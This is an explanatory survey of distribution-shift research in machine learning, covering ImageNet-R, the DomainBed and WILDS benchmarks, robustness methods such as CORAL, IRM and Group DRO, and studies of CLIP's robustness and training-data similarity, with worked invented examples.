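Researchers still use ImageNet-R, often to test models trained on pictures and text together. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on captioned pictures from the web. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that a mid-sized version of CLIP has an accuracy of 77.6% on ImageNet-R. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an accuracy of 46.8% (an error of 53.2%). Further training on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 68.4% to 81.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the renditions to 65.6%. WiSE-FT, a method that averages the parameters from before and after this training, reached 82.5% on the photographs and 75.1% on the renditions.

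These scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2020. CLIP's training pictures may well include renditions, which raises the same doubt as the Instagram data did. CLIP also classifies pictures by matching them to written descriptions of the classes, and the tester can use these to give it some information about the shift that a ResNet-50 never had. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), the descriptions for ImageNet-R call each picture "an artistic rendering" of the object, while those for ordinary photographs call it a photo.

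The strongest models of 2026 seem to have no published ImageNet-R scores. The closest recent evidence comes from *AdaLoop* (2026), which uses 24 visual tasks, such as counting points and completing jigsaws, each with an in-distribution and a shifted test set. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the in-distribution sets and 80.6% on the shifted ones, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. But these models weren't trained on the tasks, so "in-distribution" doesn't describe their training data, and the drop may only mean that the shifted questions are harder.

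## DomainBed and WILDS, and whether robustness methods beat ordinary training

An ImageNet model learns from a single collection of photographs, but many developers have data from several sources, such as three hospitals or two hundred wildlife cameras, and want a model that works on a new one. Researchers call each source a domain. In domain generalisation, a model trains on labelled data from several domains and is tested on a domain it had no data from. In domain adaptation, it also trains on unlabelled data from the test domain.

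The hope is that a pattern found in every training domain will hold in a new one. Suppose that tumours look purple at one hospital and pink at another, but have crowded cells at both. A good method should then make the model rely on the crowding and ignore the colour. Many methods do this by adding a term to the training objective:

average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Four methods come up repeatedly:

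- CORAL penalises differences between domains in the average and covariance of the network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer.
- DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from the features, and penalises features that make this easy.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.
- Group DRO, which Li and colleagues tried against shortcuts, has no such penalty. In domain generalisation it treats each domain as a group.

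### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, often reporting gains over ordinary training. But they used different networks, datasets and tuning, so nobody could tell how much of a gain came from the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and compared ordinary training with eight other methods under the same conditions.

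DomainBed has seven datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, which are colored in ColoredMNIST and rotated in the other. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with other styles, such as sketches and clip art. VLCS combines four older photograph collections, and Terra Incognita has pictures from wildlife cameras in different places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. For every method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and λ. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

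Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, the best alternative, and 66.0% for IRM. On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network than most earlier work (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18), strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers. A method may have helped a small network with weak augmentation, and some methods might still improve on ordinary training with better techniques. But a developer who can use a larger network and more augmentation would have gained little from the eight alternatives they tested.

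### Three ways to choose the final model

After training 20 versions of a model, a researcher has to pick one. With ordinary test data, the researcher can pick the version that does best on held-out images of the same kind. In domain generalisation no such images are available, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

1. Training-domain validation: hold back some images from each training domain and pick the version that does best on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
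2. Leave-one-domain-out: train with one training domain missing, test on that domain, and repeat for each of the others. Pick the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains in roughly the way they differ from each other.
3. Test-domain validation: pick the version that does best on held-out images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark a method.

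An invented example shows why the third way inflates a score. A new method has four versions:

| Version | Accuracy on held-out training-domain images | Accuracy on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 70% |
| B | 91% | 66% |
| C | 89% | 75% |
| D | 88% | 71% |

Suppose ordinary training gets 72% on the test domain when its version is chosen using the training domains. Under the same rule, the new method's inventor has to pick version A, which gets 70%, two points lower. If the inventor looks at the test domain and picks version C, which gets 75%, the method seems three points better. A developer using the method on a new domain could not choose a version this way.

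Choosing settings by accuracy on the test domain favours methods whose accuracy varies more by chance between training runs, even if the settings make no real difference. If this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 3.7 points better than a typical run. With a standard deviation of half a point, the advantage is only about 0.9 points.

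These are average accuracies over DomainBed's seven datasets for six of the nine methods:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD, another method that matches features | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
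| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by a full point under any of the rules for choosing the final model, but the choice of rule could change how the methods ranked. IRM was a point behind ordinary training under the first rule and slightly ahead under the third.

IRM's lead comes entirely from ColoredMNIST. A model that relies on colour can score well on held-out training images, but validating on images from the test domain shows that colour is misleading. With training-domain validation, IRM got 51.8% on this dataset and ordinary training got 52.0%. Test-domain validation raised these scores to 70.2% and 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was still 1.8 points behind on average.

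Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that its inventor should supply the rule. They also asked researchers to disclose when they had used the test domain to choose a model.

### Ten datasets from real uses

Few developers need a model that learns from photographs and then classifies cartoons. Koh and colleagues built WILDS with specialists in several fields, using shifts that those specialists face. The table gives the scores of models with ordinary training. The comparison score estimates how well the model would do without the shift.

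| Dataset and task | What the shifted test poses | Comparison score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1: genetic treatments of cells | New experimental batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of molecules | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
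| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photographs of fields | New countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | The worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images | New countries, the worse of town and country | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon: star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
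| Py150: the next word in computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The scores without a percentage sign use other measures. For example, PovertyMap's score is the correlation between the predicted and the measured wealth.

The gaps are large partly because WILDS includes only shifts that hurt performance. Koh and colleagues tried several other shifts in product and restaurant reviews and found only modest drops for many of them. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can hurt performance, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

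#### Tumours at a new hospital

Camelyon17 has about 450,000 small patches of lymph-node tissue, cut from 50 slides at five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Three supply the training data, and a fourth supplies a validation set for choosing the final model. Koh and colleagues kept the fifth for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive.

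Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The last figure is an average of ten training runs that differed only in their random starting points, yet their standard deviation was 6.4 points. A developer who tested the model only at the fourth hospital would have expected far better results than the model achieved at the fifth.

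#### Animals at a new camera

The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered cameras in several countries. The model assigns each photograph one of 182 labels, including "empty", which applies to about a third of them. It trains on photographs from 243 cameras and is tested on photographs from 48 others. Each camera has its own background, lighting and mix of animals, so a model can learn to associate an animal with a place.

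The score here is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of its pictures that the model identifies with how often the model is right when it names that species. Macro F1 is the average over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Koh and colleagues chose it because ecologists care most about rare and endangered animals.

Macro F1 fell from 47.0 at the familiar cameras to 31.0 at the new ones, while average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Average accuracy mostly reflects performance on empty frames and common animals, and it also depends on how many empty frames a camera takes, so an ecologist who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the decline.

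### Worst-group accuracy

An average can also hide people whom a model serves badly, which is why WILDS scores some models by worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (correct answers in group g / examples in group g).

In an invented example, a filter for toxic comments faces 1,000 comments, some of which mention a certain religion:

| Group | Comments | Correct before | Correct after |
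|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no mention | 800 | 776 (97%) | 752 (94%) |
| Harmless, with a mention | 100 | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) |
| Toxic, no mention | 80 | 60 (75%) | 60 (75%) |
| Toxic, with a mention | 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Whole set | 1,000 | 912 (91.2%) | 903 (90.3%) |

Before the change, the filter wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless comments that mentioned the religion. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 60% to 75% but lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points.

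CivilComments measures worst-group accuracy using eight identities, such as female, Muslim and Black. For the comments that mention each identity, Koh and colleagues calculate accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments, then report the lowest of all these figures. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Worst-group accuracy is also noisier because it depends on far fewer comments. Its standard deviation between training runs was 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for the average.

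The measure only covers groups that somebody has listed. For example, a filter could do badly on comments about disability without affecting this score.

### How the comparison changes the gap

To measure how much a distribution shift lowers a model's accuracy, a researcher needs to know how accurate the model would have been without the shift. Researchers usually use its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, but the test domain may be harder in itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers in some regions plant more densely, making individual heads harder to tell apart. Even a model trained in such a region would make more errors there.

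Koh and colleagues therefore prefer, where they have enough data, to compare two models on the same test domain. One has trained only on the other domains. The other has also trained on some data from the test domain. This comparison can shrink a gap or widen it:

| Dataset | Shifted accuracy | Same model on the training domains | Gap | Model that also trained on test-domain data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
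| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 93.2% | 22.9 points | 82.9% | 11.9 points |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | 35.9% | 6.0 points | 39.8% | 9.9 points |

On Camelyon17, the second model's training data included one of the test hospital's ten slides. Both models were tested on the other nine, where the first scored 71.0%. The gap between them was about half as large as in the usual comparison. This gap probably understates the harm from the shift, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital. The usual comparison may overstate the harm, because its held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which can raise a model's score on them.

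The gap grew on RxRx1. The dataset has four types of human cell, and the test batches contain relatively few of the type on which models perform worst. This makes the test a little easier than the held-out training data, which hides part of the performance drop caused by the new batches.

In one dataset, differences in accuracy that looked like the effect of a distribution shift had another cause. Koh and colleagues trained models to predict, from records of street stops by the New York police, whether the person stopped had a weapon. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between places. Training specifically on the groups or places with the worst results didn't help, so the cause was not a mismatch between training and test data. Koh and colleagues suspected that biased policing had made the records noisier for some groups, and they left the dataset out of WILDS.

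### What the methods achieved on WILDS

Koh and colleagues ran CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on nearly all of the datasets, and chose every final model on a validation set from domains that appear in neither the training data nor the test. These are the shifted scores on five of them:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
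| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

Outside CivilComments, the robustness methods generally did no better than ordinary training and sometimes did much worse. On Camelyon17, the weakest penalty tried for both CORAL and IRM performed best on the validation hospital.

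On CivilComments all three methods helped, but CORAL and IRM probably did so because Koh and colleagues' versions also showed the model more examples from the rare groups. The same team later made a similar change to ordinary training by balancing toxic and harmless comments, and it reached 66.6%. Group DRO's 70.0% is still higher, but its lead falls from 14 points to 3.4.

#### Adding unlabelled data

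Unlabelled data, such as satellite images and tissue slides that no pathologist has marked, are often plentiful. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and called the result WILDS 2.0. On most of the eight, methods could train on unlabelled data from the test domains, a large advantage that DomainBed did not allow.

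The team tried feature-matching methods such as CORAL and DANN, and self-training methods such as Noisy Student, which learn from guessed labels. They also tried SwAV, which first trains a network to group similar unlabelled pictures together. All the image classifiers in the table below except the first used data augmentation:

| Training | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|
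| Ordinary, no augmentation | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| FixMatch, a self-training method | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% |

SwAV almost eliminated the gap on Camelyon17, where it scored 92.3% on the training hospitals. It also cut the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 2.0 points. But augmentation without unlabelled data had already gained 11 points, probably because it varied the colours of the training patches much as different stains do.

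These two datasets were the only clear successes. No method beat ordinary training on the camera traps, where the unlabelled pictures came from cameras other than the test cameras. None helped on the wealth, wheat or molecule datasets either, and on the two text datasets they did about as well as ordinary training. The successful methods depend on augmentation, and nobody has an equally good way to alter a molecule or a sentence without changing its label.

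Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results, because Sagawa and colleagues ran the same programs on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches, and every method except CORAL beat ordinary training. FixMatch did very well there but badly on tumours. It guesses new labels throughout training, whereas Noisy Student, the other self-training method, finishes training a teacher model first. Early wrong guesses may therefore do lasting harm in FixMatch.

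The team had labels for some of the "unlabelled" data but had hidden them. When they used these labels in ordinary training, the model scored 58.7% on FMoW and 44.0 on the camera traps, compared with 37.8% and 32.2 for the best results without them. The pictures therefore contained useful information that none of the methods had extracted.

### Two larger comparisons

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, disagreed with DomainBed's gloomy result. They compared 19 methods on six image datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. Instead of taking each dataset's shift as given, they built three kinds of shift by controlling how two attributes, such as shape and colour, occur together in the training data:

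- Spurious correlation: most hearts are red and most squares blue in training, but not in the test.
- Low-data drift: the model sees only a handful of red shapes in training.
- Unseen data shift: the model sees no red shapes at all until the test.

Data augmentation and pretraining on ImageNet often gave large gains. The best approach against spurious correlations was to train a second network to change one attribute of a picture, such as turning a red heart blue, and to add the altered pictures to the training data. No method was best in every case, and Wiles and colleagues found no way to predict which would be best on a new dataset. Results even depended on which attribute the model had to name. On one dataset of simple shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

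The disagreement with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz is smaller than it looks because the two studies use different baselines. Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and augmentation as methods that improve on a plain network, whereas DomainBed's ordinary training already included both on its photographic datasets. The studies roughly agree on the methods that DomainBed set out to test. Wiles and colleagues found that IRM, CORAL, DANN and similar methods sometimes helped but were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

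Wiles and colleagues' results on tumours conflict more seriously with those from WILDS 2.0. They found that varying the colours of the patches lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 and that DANN was among the best methods. In WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues found a large gain from augmentation that included colour changes, and DANN scored 13.6 points lower than ordinary training. The teams used different networks and settings, and DANN compared different sets of images in the two studies. Accuracy at the test hospital also varies so much between identical runs that a ranking of methods from this one hospital deserves little trust.

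In the broadest comparison, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) varied datasets more than methods. They collected 172 pairs of datasets, one for training and one for the shifted test, and fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine designs. In-distribution and shifted accuracy tended to rise together, as earlier studies had found, but the relation depended heavily on the dataset. Improving a model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a sensible first step against an unknown shift, but it is not guaranteed to help with any particular one.

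### Results with newer models

DomainBed's procedure remains in use, often with the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests its new training method with this network. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed's finding as the reason for running a similar check on models that combine several kinds of data.

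Some newer methods do beat ordinary training, by a little. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives average accuracies over four of DomainBed's datasets:

| Training | Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 52.2% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 58.1% |
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 59.8% |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 60.8% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 61.9% |
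| Ordinary | DeiT-S, a small vision transformer | 61.9% |

SAGM, the best of the ResNet-50 methods listed, gained 2.1 points. Switching to a vision transformer and keeping ordinary training gained the same amount on average, but the transformer was 5.7 points better on DomainNet and 5.2 points worse on the wildlife cameras. The older methods also look worse here than they did in 2020. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, IRM averaged 58.7% on the same four datasets, over six points higher than here. If two runs of one method by the same procedure can differ that much, a two-point lead in a paper promoting its own method is weak evidence.

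Results also depend on how much of the network researchers train. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method gained between two and four points on three datasets when the pretrained network stayed fixed and only the parts on top of it were trained. When the whole network was trained, the method scored 95.0% on PACS photographs, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. That check covered only one test domain, and photographs are easy for a network pretrained on ImageNet because they closely resemble its training data. The method could still have an advantage on sketches.

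There is little direct evidence on whether robustness methods beat ordinary training for the strongest pretrained models. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that many methods still don't consistently beat ordinary training under fair model selection, whereas combining several trained models often brings substantial gains. It also notes that modern pretrained models already do well on tests like DomainNet without training on them. Such models have probably already been trained on many sketches and cartoons, so leaving sketches out of the last stage of training no longer makes them new to the model. DomainBed's result therefore still holds for the older methods on older networks, but its image datasets have become a poor test of whether it holds for the newest ones.

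### The case for the methods

Defenders of robustness methods can fairly blame the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, and noted that anyone who needed a cartoon classifier would label some cartoons. PACS has only four domains, which leaves three to train on, too few for a method to learn much about what tends to vary between domains. And if shortcuts still work after a benchmark's shift, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue is true of many benchmarks, a method that avoids them has no advantage on that benchmark.

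The WILDS results count against part of this defence. The benchmark's shifts come from real uses, and some of its datasets have hundreds or thousands of training domains, yet the methods did no better. Koh and colleagues offered another possible explanation, that CORAL was designed for domain adaptation, where unlabelled test data are available. WILDS 2.0 supplied such data for the tumour dataset, and CORAL still scored below ordinary training.

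A better defence is that each method assumes something about the domains that may be false. Some methods, for example, make the features look alike in every domain. Suppose 60% of the pictures from one camera are empty and 20% of those from another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both cameras, the model must label the same share q of pictures as empty at both. Its error rate is then at least |0.6 − q| at the first camera and |q − 0.2| at the second. These add up to at least 0.4, so the average error is at least 20% however good the network is, a limit that ordinary training does not have.

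Real cameras do differ in this way, because each regularly photographs different animals. But the camera-trap scores don't consistently support the argument. CORAL, which matches the features only loosely, was 1.8 points better than ordinary training in the first version of WILDS and 4.3 points worse in WILDS 2.0. The RxRx1 results fit the argument better, since all three methods did worse than ordinary training. The dataset's batches contain different types of cell, so a method that treats all batches as equivalent may remove real biological differences along with incidental differences between experiments.

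A method can help when its assumption does fit. Group DRO minimises error on the worst group, and it did best on CivilComments, where the score was accuracy on the worst group. IRM's inventors devised the coloured digits to contain the kind of shortcut that IRM is meant to remove. Even on those digits, IRM clearly beat ordinary training only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the final model on the test domain. A developer who wants to use IRM therefore has to know that its assumption holds and needs a way to recognise a good version of the model without data from the place where it will be used.

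## CLIP and LAION-C, where the training data may already contain the shift

OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of web images and captions, and it did far better on natural distribution shifts than earlier classifiers. Researchers have since tried to find out whether CLIP is more robust to shift or had already trained on similar images.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task: given a picture, the model has to work out which of 32,768 randomly chosen texts came with it. Two networks do this together. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The training program compares every picture i in a batch with every text j, using a similarity s(i, j) that is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. It then converts the similarities into probabilities:

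p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)/T) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/T).

The sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and T controls how much of the probability goes to the best match. Contrastive training raises the probability of the true text for each picture and of the true picture for each text.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a tester writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes. If the similarity is 0.30 for the dog description and 0.25 for a cat one, and the temperature T is 0.01, the probability of "dog" is 99.3%.

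The best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation pictures this way. An ordinary ResNet-101 has the same accuracy, so CLIP's developers compared the two on natural shifts, including ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 points |
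| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 points |

The difference on ImageNet-A is exaggerated, because a ResNet-101 probably shares the weaknesses of the ResNet-50s used to select ImageNet-A's pictures. CLIP still gained 40 points on ObjectNet, whose pictures were not selected that way.

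Testers can also give CLIP a test's own class names. One of the video collections that Taori and colleagues used has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks, so testers count an ImageNet model's answer as right if it predicts baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. With CLIP they can use "person" directly. Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy on that collection by 26.9 points, but added only 2.3 points on ObjectNet and nothing on the other datasets in the table, so the change in class names can't explain most of the jump.

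OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" by learning whatever works on the benchmark they are trained for. To test this, it trained a simple classifier for ImageNet on top of CLIP's features. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, but fell by 1.9 to 4.7 points on the other four datasets. This fits the suggestion but doesn't explain what made CLIP robust to begin with, since CLIP differed from earlier models in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions and its training objective.

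### Separating the possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They compared models by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 on these texts with CLIP's method and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

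Fang and colleagues then kept a varied set of pictures and removed nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They took a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of the pictures, labelled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names.

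| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model, which had no language model, had about the same effective robustness as CLIP. Captions therefore seem to help mainly because they let developers use a wide range of pictures without paying anyone to label them.

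Two other possible causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images alone gave little or no effective robustness. The wording of the class descriptions changed CLIP's accuracy a lot. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training pictures almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. They ruled out the number of pictures as the cause by citing the earlier experiments, in which training on less data left effective robustness unchanged. That argument is weaker than the others because CLIP trained on over 300 times as many pictures as there are in ImageNet. The YFCC models also had only half of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. The experiments are strong evidence that the source of the pictures matters,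 but they don't show which of its properties is responsible.

### Similar pictures in the training data

One possible property is similarity to the test set. A training set can contain the test pictures themselves, or other pictures with the same kind of shift, such as sketches. Both are contamination, but they have different effects.

Copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data seem to have little effect on its accuracy. CLIP's developers searched the training data for near copies of pictures from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed CLIP's accuracy on a dataset by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet can't overlap with the training data, because its pictures are newer.

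Pictures similar to the test images are harder to rule out. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures that researchers use to train their own versions of CLIP. They measured how similar two pictures were by comparing the numbers that a CLIP image network computes for them. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a near copy.

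That correlation could have another cause, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. So they removed similar pictures and trained CLIP again. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture x that was closer:

delete x if s(t, x) > max over z in ImageNet of s(t, z).

The researchers started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training pictures. In the final dataset, no test picture had a closer match among the LAION pictures than among ImageNet's training pictures.

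| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy would get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's advantage over such a model was therefore about 36 points before the similar pictures were removed and 31 points afterwards, so those pictures explain roughly a seventh of the advantage.

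But the procedure left many sketches in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted the most similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of cats and chairs, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and explained that removing a whole style would need a near-perfect way to recognise it. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph should count as a sketch.

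*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a later paper by much of the same team, filtered renditions out of LAION and trained CLIP on the natural pictures that remained. It found that a significant part of CLIP's accuracy on renditions had come from training on renditions. The two studies are compatible, since CLIP doesn't need a close match for each test picture but still benefits greatly from having seen the style. A high score on ImageNet-R is therefore good evidence that a web-trained model can recognise drawings, but not that it could handle a style that wasn't in its training data.

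CLIP's failures support this reading. It correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard, very easy dataset on which people get 99.75%. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor generalisation to pictures that the training data didn't cover. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did no better than the corresponding standard models on the paper's robustness tests, except those for natural shifts. CLIP's advantage is largest where the web has many relevant pictures.

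### Effective robustness when models have different training data

CLIP was compared with a ResNet-101 matched to it on ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet's validation images are in-distribution for the ResNet-101 but already a mild shift for CLIP, which didn't train on ImageNet. A web-trained model that matches an ImageNet-trained model on those images may be better overall, in which case we should expect it to score higher on a third dataset.

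An invented example shows how the choice of test can create apparent robustness. One model trained on ImageNet and another on web pictures. Each takes three tests: held-out ImageNet pictures, held-out web pictures and a shifted set. To keep the arithmetic simple, the predictions use plain percentages instead of the logit scale. Suppose the two baselines are

- for models trained on ImageNet: shifted accuracy = 0.8 × ImageNet accuracy − 10
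- for models trained on web pictures: shifted accuracy = 0.8 × web accuracy − 2.

| | ImageNet-trained model | Web-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 75% | 65% |
| Web accuracy | 55% | 75% |
| Shifted accuracy | 50% | 58% |
| Effective robustness, ImageNet baseline | 0 | +16 points |
| Effective robustness, web baseline | +8 points | 0 |

Each model looks robust when measured against the baseline for the other model's training data. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but they can't both be valid measures of which model handles distribution shift better.

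*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes predicting shifted accuracy from several in-distribution tests at once, so that they cover the training data of all the models. With two tests, the baseline is

logit β(x₁, x₂) = w₀ + w₁ × logit(x₁) + w₂ × logit(x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are a model's accuracies on the two tests and the weights come from a fit to models of both kinds. In the invented example, suppose the fit is 0.4 × ImageNet accuracy + 0.6 × web accuracy − 13, again in plain percentages. It predicts 50% for the first model and 58% for the second, so both have an effective robustness of zero. A third model with 70% on both tests and 65% on the shifted set would beat its prediction of 57% by 8 points, and neither home advantage could explain that. With the corrected measure, the large gains of CLIP-like models shrank.

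The web-trained model in the example is still eight points better on the shifted set, and a developer who expects such pictures should use it. The correction only changes the explanation for this advantage, which becomes good accuracy on a wider range of pictures rather than a special resistance to change. The correction also requires a labelled test set that represents the web data, and finding one is much harder than holding back part of ImageNet.

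*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measures shift only from ImageNet and finds most zero-shot CLIP models "without doubt significantly more robust" than supervised models. This method is reasonable for studying how accuracy changes from ImageNet to sketches, but it can't show that CLIP handles a shift from its own training data equally well.

### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune CLIP on their own labelled pictures, which can undo part of its robustness advantage. The fall in CLIP's ImageNet-R accuracy after further training on ImageNet already suggested this. *Interpreting CLIP* found that fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the robustness of the CLIP models it examined, though a significant part remained.

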